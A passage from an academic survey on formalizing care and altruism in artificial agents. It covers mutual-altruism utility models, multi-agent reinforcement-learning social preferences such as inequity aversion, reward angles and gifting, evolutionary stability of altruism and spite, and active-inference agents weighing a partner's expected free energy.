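One parent is more altruistic than another if the child always likes the first parent's choices at least as much, whatever the child's preferences. Dziewulski and Woźny call a parent altruistic if that parent is more altruistic, in this sense, than someone who has the same core preferences and always follows them. They prove that this is equivalent to the Pareto principle, which requires the parent to follow their core preferences whenever the child's preferences agree with them. This condition is weak, since a parent who ignores the child altogether also meets it. The comparison between parents is more informative, and it can in principle be tested from their choices. But the child in this model has no influence on the parent's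 outcome, and Dziewulski and Woźny leave two-sided care for later work, so for now models of mutual care have to use numerical utilities.

### Private or total utility

Jamison argues for counting totals on the grounds that if Alice is glad because Bob is happy, it shouldn't matter to her where his happiness comes from. Simon and colleagues also consider Bob's total value the more faithful account of what he wants. According to them, Bell and Keeney object that totals count the same benefit twice, since Bob enjoys his dinner, which pleases Alice, which pleases Bob again. Simon and colleagues answer that solving the equations together finds the one consistent set of values without endless adding up.

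That deals with the infinite regress but leaves a question of fairness. Suppose a robot maximizes the sum of three people's total utilities. The woman with the plates and her brother give each other a weight of 0.5, and their neighbor has no such tie to anyone. The sum of the siblings' totals is twice the sum of their private utilities, so the robot counts each sibling at 2 and the neighbor at 1. It would therefore choose a benefit of 10 for the woman over one of 15 for the neighbor, favoring people whom others love over those who are alone. A robot that sums private utilities instead weights all three equally.

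Double counting can also harm the people it seems to favor. Suppose Alice and Bob are considering a dishwasher that costs \$1,500. Each would pay \$600 for their own use of it and another \$300 for the other's pleasure in it. These amounts total \$1,800, so buying it seems worthwhile. But if they split the price, each pays \$750 for something worth \$600 to them, and each is also sorry about the other's loss. The \$1,800 total mistakenly includes their concern for each other's enjoyment but not for each other's money. They should compare the price only with the private amounts, which total \$1,200.

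Malice gives a stronger reason to leave part of a person's total out of what a robot values. Suppose Bob resents a neighbor, so that his total rises by 0.5 for every unit of private utility she loses. A robot that gives Bob's total a weight of 1 and the neighbor's private utility a weight of 0.3 puts a net weight of −0.2 on her private utility (0.3 − 0.5), so it will hinder her when that takes little effort.

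Self-sacrifice, unlike malice, can be a reason to count the recipient's concern for others. If a mother gives her child the larger share of a meal, a robot that counts only her private utility will try to get the food back onto her plate. A robot that counts her total utility, including her concern for others, will help her feed the child. But she may be neglecting herself because she has learned to expect little, in which case the second robot will support that neglect. A designer could keep the recipient's positive weights on others and set the negative ones to zero, which deals with malice but doesn't resolve the mother's case. No property of the matrix determines which of someone's concerns a helper should adopt. Many learning agents avoid the issue by counting only the rewards that others receive from the environment, which prevents the loop of mutual care.

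Very strong mutual care can also end in deadlock. Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) poses a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other and wear gauges that display their happiness. When the product of their weights exceeds 1, they disagree at any efficient division only because each wants the other to have the better part. With weights of 2 in the linear formula, the better part is the smaller plate, because the signs flip and spaghetti becomes a burden that each would rather bear alone. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* (2005) shows that this transition also occurs with more general utility functions and in relationships that aren't altruistic.

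Deadlock can occur even without flipped signs. Suppose two lovers are dividing six portions, and each ranks divisions by their own share times the square of the other's. At three portions each, both want to hand one over and neither wants to receive one. If either can give without the other's consent, no division satisfies them both. A rule requiring consent would leave them at three each.

In this example, each lover puts a weight of 2 directly on the other's private utility (the logarithm of the share). Two agents who care about each other's totals can't get into this position if their weights are positive and $ab$ is below 1, because at least one weight must be below 1. This is an advantage of nested altruism with the convergence condition, because a designer who sets weights on private utility has to impose a similar limit separately.

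### When altruism lowers total welfare

Even a well-defined care objective can make a group worse off. In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), Corts uses a simple game-theoretic model to challenge the idea that welfare improves when everyone tries to maximize others' welfare as well as their own. He first shows that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have.

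For example, Alice and Bob have each booked the kitchen for an hour, which is enough for a snack worth 2. If one cancels, that person gets 0 and the other has two hours, enough for a proper meal worth 8. If both cancel, both get 0. Selfish people keep their bookings. If each gives the other's private utility a weight of 0.5, each prefers to cancel if the other doesn't (4 against 3) and to keep the booking if the other cancels (8 against 0). One of them should cancel, but their preferences don't determine which, so both might cancel.

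Corts's second result holds even without such confusion. When agents care about others but give their own utility more weight, total welfare can be lower than among selfish agents. Suppose Alice decides whether to lend Bob her car for his vacation, while Bob books a campsite either nearby or far away. In each cell, the first number is Alice's private utility and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob books nearby | Bob books far away |
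|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps the car | 9, 4 | 5, 0 |
| Alice lends the car | 8, 7 | 0, 12 |

If both are selfish, Alice keeps the car whatever Bob does, so he books nearby and the total is 13. If each gives the other a weight of 0.5, she lends it whatever he does. If he books nearby, lending is worth 11.5 to her and keeping the car is worth 11. If he books far away, the values are 6 and 5. With the car available, he prefers the distant campsite, which is worth 12 to him compared with 11 for the nearby one, and the total falls to 12. If both weights are 1, she lends the car, he stays nearby and the total is 15.

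Lending the car raises the total by 2 if Bob's plans stay the same, but the way he responds to the loan does damage. He cares enough to be worth trusting a little, but not enough to give up a trip that harms her more than it benefits him. In this game, the problem occurs when the shared weight is between 5/12 and 5/8. A designer who raised the weights gradually would therefore see outcomes get worse before they improved.

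The result fails when both weights are exactly 1. Both agents then want the highest total, so neither gains by changing strategy alone once they reach it, though they may still have trouble coordinating on it. The result also fails when only one agent adapts. If a robot helps someone whose behavior doesn't depend on the robot's weight, raising that weight towards 1 can never lower their combined private utility.

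Ray and Vohra prove another exception, that every equilibrium of a coherent system is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The theorem covers love, hate and mixtures of the two. However, it assumes that one agent's actions affect another only through the first agent's own utility, and that the system stays coherent when some agents' utilities are held fixed. In the linear model, the first assumption means that the best thing Alice can do for Bob is to look after herself. Bob's trip violates this assumption, because it deprives Alice of her car however much he enjoys it. Opening a cupboard for someone also violates it, because it changes that person's situation directly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality when agents help each other in this way.

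## Adding others' rewards to a learning agent's own

The simplest way to make a learning agent care about others is to add their rewards to its own. Most work on this comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent normally treats the others as part of the environment and learns to raise its own reward. This works poorly in a social dilemma, where individuals can gain by acting in ways that leave the group worse off. Experiments often use two simulated dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other unpicked apples, so agents destroy their own supply if they pick every apple.

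### A weighted sum of rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used the blend of own and other's reward described earlier, with weight $\lambda$ on the other. In a Stag Hunt, two agents each choose between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. Suppose mushrooms are always worth 1, a shared stag is worth 2 to each, and an agent that hunts alone gets −2. Both do best if they hunt together, but a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to join in. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold falls to 37.5%, because an agent that gathers mushrooms now also counts its partner's loss from hunting alone.

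Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's $\lambda$ enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. In their simulations, making one of the two agents prosocial worked almost as well as making both so. In larger groups, the effect depended on who played with whom. Making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted when the other four agents played only with that one, but had little influence when all five played with each other. In a game where the least effort by any member determines what everyone earns, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

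The theorem assumes that the partner learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that the agent should play selfishly if its partner doesn't adapt, and that in a true social dilemma a partner may exploit the agent's concern for it. They also mostly keep $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below. At those values, an agent gives up its own reward only when the total rises. With $\lambda$ near 1, it may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair.

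### Envy, guilt and levelling down

A weighted sum ignores how evenly the agents share the rewards. The economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. In a group of $N$, agent $i$ with reward $r_i$ maximizes

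$$U_i = r_i - \frac{v}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{g}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The weight $v$ sets the penalty for having less reward than others, a simple version of envy, and $g$ sets the penalty for having more, a simple version of guilt. Because agents eat apples at different moments, they compare running totals of reward in which older rewards count for progressively less.

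The 2018 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but later work followed their pattern. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and compared them with ordinary selfish learners, which failed in both games. In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents found a solution in which two of them regularly cleaned the river, while envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent was enough to keep the apples growing. It did this by firing a beam that took 1 point from itself and 50 from the agent it hit, so the group lost a great deal of reward to penalties. Guilt avoided those losses, but it worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could easily exploit the guilty ones.

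Envy can also make an agent destroy what others have. In another game, one agent had half as many apples as the other and could press a button that removed the other's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else. Under the formula, levelling down raises an agent's score whenever $v$ is positive. If an agent has 2 points and its partner has 6, the agent's score is $2 - 4v$, and destroying the partner's extra 4 points raises it to 2.

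Guilt can also produce waste, but only above a certain weight. Suppose one agent has 6 points and another has 2. If the richer agent gives the other a point, it loses 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it benefits from giving when $g$ is above 0.5. If it throws the point away, the gap narrows by only 1, so it benefits only when $g$ is above 1. In this case, a $g$ between 0.5 and 1 encourages generosity without waste.

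### A target ratio of rewards

Social value orientation is a psychologist's measure of how someone prefers to split rewards with others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target. They describe any split by an angle,

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{\text{others}}}{r_{\text{self}}}\right)$$

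where $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the rest of the group. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. The agent then maximizes

$$U = r_{\text{self}} - w\,\left|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta\right|$$

so $w$ determines how much it minds missing its target.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

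| Population | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Equality here runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same. The populations of pure altruists earned a lot of reward but divided it very unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, so most did the work that earned no reward, and a few ended up eating the apples even though they preferred not to. A similar problem arises in the example of Romeo and Juliet's spaghetti.

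McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and agents' median return was higher in varied populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the best varied populations differ from the uniform ones in their average target as well as in its spread. At 45°, where the averages match, variety made little difference to total return. The results are therefore clearer evidence for a target high enough to motivate work but below 90° than for diversity itself.

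Under the reward-angle formula, an agent can also gain utility by discarding its own reward, even though this helps nobody. Suppose an agent has a reward of 6, the others average 2, and the target angle is 45°. The agent's angle is 18.4°, which is 26.6° too low. If it has a single partner and can give that partner 2 points, both end up with 4 and the agent reaches the target. If it can't give, it can still reach 45° by discarding 4 points, which leaves it with 2, equal to the others' average. Discarding changes its utility from $6 - 26.6w$ to 2, so the agent gains once $w$ exceeds about 0.15 per degree.

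That threshold depends on the size of the rewards, because the angle depends only on their ratio. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.2, the angle is still 18.4° but the threshold falls to 0.015. A weight that is safe in one environment can therefore encourage waste in another with smaller rewards. McKee and colleagues used weights of 0.2 in Harvest and 0.1 in Cleanup but did not state whether they measured angles in degrees or radians. In radians, the threshold in the earlier example would be about 8.6, far above both weights.

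### Altruism and fairness in one formula

A designer can favor equal splits without ever rewarding waste. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which carries a 2022 conference header but appeared online in July 2026, took a function from economics that does this:

$$U = \left((1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + \lambda\,r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

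With $\rho = 1$, this is the ordinary weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, the agent puts more emphasis on whoever has less, until at minus infinity only the smaller reward counts. For rewards of 6 and 2 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the utility is 4 at $\rho = 1$, about 3.5 as $\rho$ approaches 0, and 2 at minus infinity. For positive rewards, the utility never rises when one agent's reward falls and no other agent's reward rises.

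The next table compares the four terms in two situations. In the first, the agent has a reward of 6, its partner has 2, and the agent discards 4. In the second, the agent has 2 and its partner's reward rises from 6 to 8. The envy and guilt weights are the ones that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, and the last row uses the values Wei and colleagues chose for Cleanup.

| Term | Change in utility when the agent discards 4 | Change in utility when the partner gains 2 |
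|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.5$ | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Inequity aversion, $v = 5$, $g = 0.05$ | −3.8 | −10.0 |
| 45° target, $w = 0.2$ per degree | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Altruism with fairness, $\lambda = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.2$ | −0.9 | +1.1 |

Inequity aversion and the angle target can both make an agent worse off because another agent gained, which is odd for an objective meant to represent care. The weighted sum and the combined formula never do this while $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

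Wei and colleagues also apply their formula to expected future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues used past rewards. They trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts fail. Both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs with the combined formula, in 2 with inequity aversion, and in none when agents maximized either their own reward or the group's average. In those cases one agent did all the cleaning. The pair's total reward per step was 0.31 with the combined formula, 0.18 with the group average, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 with selfish agents.

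When the two parameters were varied separately, a higher $\lambda$ made agents clean more overall, while a lower $\rho$ made them share the cleaning more evenly. In Harvest, the combined formula also scored highest, with 0.72 against 0.58 for the group average, but this comparison used only one random seed. Most of the evidence is from pairs of agents. In a group of five playing Harvest, strengthening fairness alone didn't stop the agents from depleting the apples.

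### Fitting guilt to people

All these formulas contain weights, which designers usually choose by trying many values and keeping whichever works best. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to take the weight from human data instead. They used a brain-imaging study in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a risky lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner. The weight comes from participants' ratings of their own happiness, not from the brain scans, although the paper's subtitle calls the method "neurally grounded". It measures how much more participants' happiness fell after a partner's bad result when they, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

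The estimated guilt weight was 1.118. Mehta and Shah then trained simulated agents with a penalty of that size for risky choices that turned out badly for a partner. These agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human figure of 48.4%. Agents with a weight of 1 chose it 39.8% of the time, and agents with no guilt penalty chose it 10.1% of the time.

This close match is weak evidence about human guilt. The standard error of the estimate is 7.39, so the data are compatible with a weight of zero or with a large one of either sign ($p = 0.44$). The units also don't match, because the weight is in points on a happiness scale but multiplies an amount of lottery winnings in the simulation. With one training run per condition, the agreement could easily be luck. Measuring the weight is still sensible, and the choice tasks used to estimate welfare trade-off ratios would give a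 number in the right units.

### Caring without seeing others' rewards

So far each agent has simply been told what the others earned. A simulator can provide this, but a robot in a kitchen has no such access. In October 2026, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed the requirement. Each agent $i$ learns a model $f_i$ that predicts its own reward, and applies this model to agent $j$:

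$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

Here $o_j$ and $o'_j$ are what $j$ observed before and after its action $a_j$. An agent that has learned that an apple is worth 1 to itself assumes that it is worth 1 to anyone who eats it. The agent then puts these estimates into a standard social preference. The method still requires access to the others' observations and actions during training.

Mohamed and colleagues tested several preferences in three games, with eight runs of each. In Escape Room, some agents must give up 1 point of reward to pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. Selfish agents never learned to pull it. The best agents using estimates of others' rewards reached the maximum group total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

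In Cleanup, the highest total, 1,530 apples, came from agents that saw the true rewards and simply valued the others' gains. But the poorest of the five earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. These agents also forecast what the others would earn later. This was important because when inequity-averse agents saw only the true rewards to date, a strong guilt penalty made them stop eating altogether. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. The formula for guilt predicts this kind of waste, and the agents had no easy way to give apples to each other.

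However, when agents could see only the part of the map around them, the forecast made them react to reward gaps that didn't exist, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, using the true rewards gave the highest total, though nearly all of the extra apples went to one agent.

Self-reference also relies on everyone valuing the same things. To test this, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 to two of the five Cleanup agents and 1 to the rest. Agents with estimated rewards still shared more evenly than those with true rewards, at a similar total. But the agents that valued apples more didn't get more of them under either method. A person who hates apples would fare even worse with a helper that used self-reference, because it would keep working to supply them.

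### Maximizing someone else's reward outright

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, makes the same assumption in a proposal for language models. Hewson's concern is that training on human approval makes a model seem kind, while other drives built into it, such as curiosity or a drive for influence, may pull in another direction. The remedy is a drive for kindness, which Hewson defines as the motivation to maximize the reward of a target individual:

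$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the target's situation after the model has acted and $a_{t+1}$ is what the target does next. The model's own reward doesn't appear in this expression. Kindness is meant to work alongside the model's other motives and counteract them.

The method depends on knowing $R_{\text{target}}$. Hewson's first version assumes that the target has the same reward function as the model and would behave as the model would. In a conversation, the model writes a message, then writes the target's reply itself. It swaps the names so that it occupies the target's position, calculates the reward it would have received in that position, and trains on that reward.

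Part of this reward is the approval score used to train the model as an assistant, which may not reflect the other person's wellbeing. If a worried person asks for advice, the model predicts her reply, and the procedure scores that reply as if an assistant had written it. A model could score well by prompting polite, articulate replies, even if she was still just as worried. Hewson acknowledges that people's wants will be far from the model's own, and suggests learning them from behavior with a separate set of weights. That would bring back the problems of goal inference, including the fact that someone's reward can't be identified from behavior alone. Hewson also notes that a target might ask for something unkind to a third person, whom the objective ignores. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unknown whether even the simple version makes a model kinder.

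### Care or a tool for group performance

Hewson wants agents to be kind for the target's sake, but most of the other researchers want better results for the group. Peysakhovich and Lerer defend prosocial rewards by arguing that they can raise the prosocial agent's own long-run payoff. McKee and colleagues chose their penalty weights to maximize total return. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt stopped helping in Cleanup if the penalty arrived late, which suggests that guilt works partly by giving early feedback to agents that are bad at connecting their actions with distant consequences.

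Selfish agents can sometimes get a similar benefit. In Wang, Beliaev and colleagues' *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents cared only about their own reward but could give some of it away. With a gift $x_i$ from each agent, agent $i$ receives

$$r_i - x_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

so gifts don't change the group's total. In a Stag Hunt where hunting alone costs 10, pairs learned to hunt together in 19.0% of 1,024 runs with gifts and in none without. Where it costs 6, gifts raised the rate from 8.6% to 21.4%, but where it costs only 2, they lowered it slightly, from 25.4% to 22.0%.

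Wang and colleagues prove that these agents give nothing once their behavior has settled, because in a single round an agent always does better by keeping its gift. A gift arrives whatever the recipient does, so it can't change which action is better for the recipient. Gifts help only by changing the course of learning, and about four in five pairs still ended up gathering mushrooms.

But an agent's objective doesn't depend on why its designer chose it. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum will accept a small loss for another's large gain even when the group's performance isn't at stake. Hughes and colleagues observed something similar in a game where one agent started with all the apples and could send its uneaten ones to the other. Sending them could only reduce its own reward and created no new apples. Selfish agents kept them, but guilty agents sent some. By the definition used here,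 the weighted sum and Wei's combined formula are care objectives. Envy isn't care in any ordinary sense, and an agent with a target angle cares at best about the ratio between its own reward and others'.

An agent trained to increase others' rewards may still learn only a narrow way of doing so. McKee and colleagues describe agents in uniform populations that did the prosocial work in the same way however much the rest of their group changed. An agent that cleans the river out of habit would not help someone with a different problem.

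People respond to the difference between selfish and prosocial agents. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 101 people play a game in which taking a coin of the partner's color earns 1 point and subtracts 2 from the partner's score. Players rated prosocial agents (45° target) as much warmer than selfish ones (0° target). They also preferred the prosocial agents as partners, even when half of the prosocial agent's actions were random and none of the selfish agent's were. The prosocial agents had learned to leave the players' coins alone, and players were judging this conduct in one-minute games, so an agent that avoided those coins for purely strategic reasons would have looked just as warm.

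### When selection favors altruism or spite

If prosocial preferences can pay off for the agent that has them, selection might produce them without a designer. McKee and colleagues suggest using evolutionary methods to find good mixtures of social value orientations. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, analyze what selection would favor. In their main example, two agents choose how much effort to make, and agent $i$ receives

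$$u_i = a_i(\kappa a_j + m - a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is its own effort, $a_j$ the other's, and $m$ a positive constant. If $\kappa$ is positive, each agent's effort benefits the other, and if it is negative, each agent's effort harms the other. Selection acts on $u_i$, but an agent chooses its effort to maximize $u_i + w\,u_j$, and both agents know each other's weights. Earlier work by Possajennikov showed that exactly one weight can resist invasion by every other:

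$$w^* = \frac{\kappa}{2-\kappa}$$

For $\kappa = 0.5$ the stable weight is 1/3, which is altruism, and for $\kappa = -0.5$ it is −0.2, which is spite.

Altruistic and spiteful preferences survive in this model because other agents can see them. Let $m = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. Two selfish agents get 0.444 each. An altruist with a weight of 1/3 who meets a selfish agent gets 0.446, because the selfish agent expects the altruist to work harder and therefore gains by working harder too. Once everyone has this weight, each gets 0.469. Selection stops there, short of the best outcome of 0.5 each, which would require a weight of 1. With $\kappa = -0.5$, a spiteful agent gains by making its partner work less, but when all agents are spiteful each gets 0.156, less than the 0.160 that selfish agents would get.

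DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that this result excludes agents that commit to one action and ignore what others want. When they allow such agents, altruism and spite are no longer the only stable outcomes. If calculating a best response lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish action every time. Altruism or spite can return when agents face several different games and learning a separate action for each lowers payoffs enough, because agents can instead use one rule, "maximize my payoff plus $w$ times yours", in every game.

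In simulations with two games, an even mixture of $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\kappa = -0.5$ led to mild altruism. But when a slightly beneficial game ($\kappa = 0.05$) was mixed with a very harmful one ($\kappa = -0.75$), spite took over even if the harmful game made up only about a tenth of encounters. Selecting agents by their individual rewards could therefore make them spiteful even if only a minority of situations are hostile.

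The analysis also assumes that signals are honest. DiGiovanni and colleagues justify this assumption by citing results showing that players can learn each other's preferences over repeated encounters, but they accept that agents often have reason to deceive. In the example with $\kappa = 0.5$, a selfish agent that passed for an altruist when meeting another selfish agent would get 0.450, more than the 0.446 that a real altruist gets.

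## Weighing another agent's expected free energy

Agents built on active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience, choose actions by minimizing a single score, expected free energy. They have a model of the world and a probability distribution over the observations they prefer to make, but no separate reward function, so a designer can't make them care about someone by adding that person's reward to their own. The designer can instead have the agent estimate expected free energy from that person's point of view as well, and choose actions that lower both scores.

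### Preferences written as expectations

The agent's model describes how hidden states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states. The agent uses this model to infer what state it is probably in and what it would observe after each possible course of action. Its preferences are a distribution $P(o)$ that gives high probability to the observations it wants. The surprise of an observation is $-\ln P(o)$, so an unwanted observation counts as surprising.

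Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, give a compact account of the score. For a course of action $\pi$ and one step into the future, it is

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left[Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\right]\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(o)\right]$$

where $Q$ is the agent's belief about the hidden state $s$. The first expectation is information gain, or how far the observation is likely to change the agent's beliefs. The second measures how well the likely observations match its preferences. The agent then picks actions with a probability that grows with $\exp(-G)$, which is noisy-rational choice again.

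Suppose the woman with the plates assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding the left cupboard open and 0.1 to finding it shut. A shut door then has a surprise of 2.30 and an open one 0.11, so opening it lowers her score by 2.20. The robot prefers to stand still and assigns that a probability of 0.6, against 0.4 for moving, so moving raises its own score by 0.41. If the robot weights her score by $\lambda$ and its own by $1-\lambda$, it opens the door when $\lambda$ is above about 0.16.

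The robot could also lower her score through the information term. If she thinks it equally likely that the left or the right cupboard has room for the plates, letting her see inside lowers her score by up to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

### Care in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Albarracin and colleagues studied this kind of weighting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent minimizes

$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

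for each of its two actions. Mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both choose at the same time, so each has to predict the other. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$, the expected payoffs are:

| Agent's action | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3p$ | $3p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 2p$ |
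| Defect | $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ | $1 - p$ |

Cooperating therefore costs the agent $1 + p$ and gives its partner $4 - p$. The weighted advantage of cooperating is

$$\lambda(4-p) - (1-\lambda)(1+p) = 5\lambda - p - 1$$

so the agent favors cooperation when $5\lambda$ exceeds $p + 1$. The threshold for $\lambda$ runs from 0.2, if the partner is certain to defect, to 0.4, if it is certain to cooperate.

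An agent with $\lambda = 0.3$ favors cooperating with a partner it expects to defect and defecting against one it expects to cooperate, which is the reverse of reciprocity. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3.

Albarracin and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same $\lambda$. Learning agents used their partner's past moves to update their beliefs about the partner, including how much it cared.

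| $\lambda$ | No learning | Learning | Learning, with one agent planning three rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Among agents that learned, mutual cooperation passed 50% near $\lambda = 0.40$ and 80% by 0.50. The formula explains most of this. With the simulations' precision of $\beta = 4$, an agent cooperates with probability $1/(1+\exp(-4(5\lambda - p - 1)))$. If the agents predict each other correctly, this probability must equal $p$. Solving for $p$ gives 0.74 at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 0.91 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The chance that both cooperate is $p^2$, or 55% and 83%, close to the simulated figures.

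### Prediction, planning and concern

Learning to predict a partner didn't make agents with $\lambda = 0$ cooperate, whereas pairs with $\lambda = 0.6$ and the same learning system both cooperated in 95% of rounds. But the failure at $\lambda = 0$ was almost guaranteed, because the agents considered only the current round, where the advantage of cooperating is $-(p+1)$, which is negative whatever the agent predicts. A selfish agent that looked further ahead might cooperate to keep a partner cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, agents with $\lambda = 0.3$ cooperated in 47% of rounds when they considered one round at a time and in 95% when they planned two rounds ahead. Prediction can also matter more than the comparison between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.6$ suggests. Learning nearly doubled mutual cooperation when both agents had a weight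 of 0.4 and both could learn, although Albarracin and colleagues call the effect of prediction modest because learning added at most 5.8 percentage points against a partner with a fixed weight of 0.7.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) uses a different design and independently supports separating knowledge of another agent's condition from concern for it. Its agents learned by reinforcement to keep their own internal condition within healthy limits. Some could observe a partner's condition, while others had their own condition directly coupled to their partner's. In three simple environments, helpful behavior emerged only with the coupling, when a partner's distress could affect the agent's own wellbeing.

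### Concern that nobody returns

An agent with $\lambda = 0.6$ cooperates with a selfish partner that defects, and ends up about 5 points behind in every round. Better prediction doesn't protect it. When its partner always defected, the agent forecast this almost perfectly and still cooperated. Under the formula, expecting defection strengthens the agent's reason to cooperate, because the advantage of cooperating is 2 if it is sure its partner will defect and only 1 if it is sure its partner will cooperate.

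Whether this is a failure depends on what the agent's points represent. If it defected too, both would get 1, so because of its concern it loses 1 point a round and its partner gains 4, which is a good trade by its own objective. A machine with no interests of its own loses nothing that matters to it. But if its points represent time or money that it could have spent on someone else, a selfish partner can take those resources from people who need them more.

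Albarracin and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet implemented, making $\lambda$ depend on how much the partner seems to care in return. This would suit trading partners, but a caregiver who followed it would withdraw help from people who can't return it, such as infants or patients with advanced dementia. A better rule for a caregiver might limit how much any one recipient can take, whether or not that person cares about the caregiver.

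### Payoffs under another name

In these simulations, $G_{\text{other}}$ is the negative of the partner's expected payoff. The agents therefore make the same trade-off as agents that maximize the blend of their own and the other's reward. This is possible because, as *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) points out, a designer can recast any objective as surprise minimization by choosing suitable preferences.

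For example, if the payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1 and preferred probabilities are proportional to their exponentials, a selfish agent "expects" to exploit its partner 86% of the time and to cooperate with it 12% of the time. The two outcomes differ by exactly 2 in surprise, as they do in payoff, so the new notation changes none of the agent's choices.

Albarracin and colleagues accept that any system with separate parts for prediction and valuation should behave similarly. They argue that active inference puts the agent's own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of information on one scale, whereas other methods would have to add an exploration bonus by hand. In the versions that learn, the agent gets credit for finding out how much its partner cares. This credit is for the agent's own information gain, which counts in full whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the partner's information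 gain is left out. The simulations also didn't isolate the effect of the information-gain term, so they provide little evidence about expected free energy as a care objective in its own right.

An agent's curiosity can also harm the recipient. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes a hypothetical soft robot that keeps an older person company, roughly as a cat would. The robot learns about the person through touch sensors, and some extreme movements would give it a lot of information but would probably distress the person. To prevent these movements, a designer has to make the robot's estimate of the person's distress outweigh its own information gain.

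### Robots that give way and agents that share beliefs

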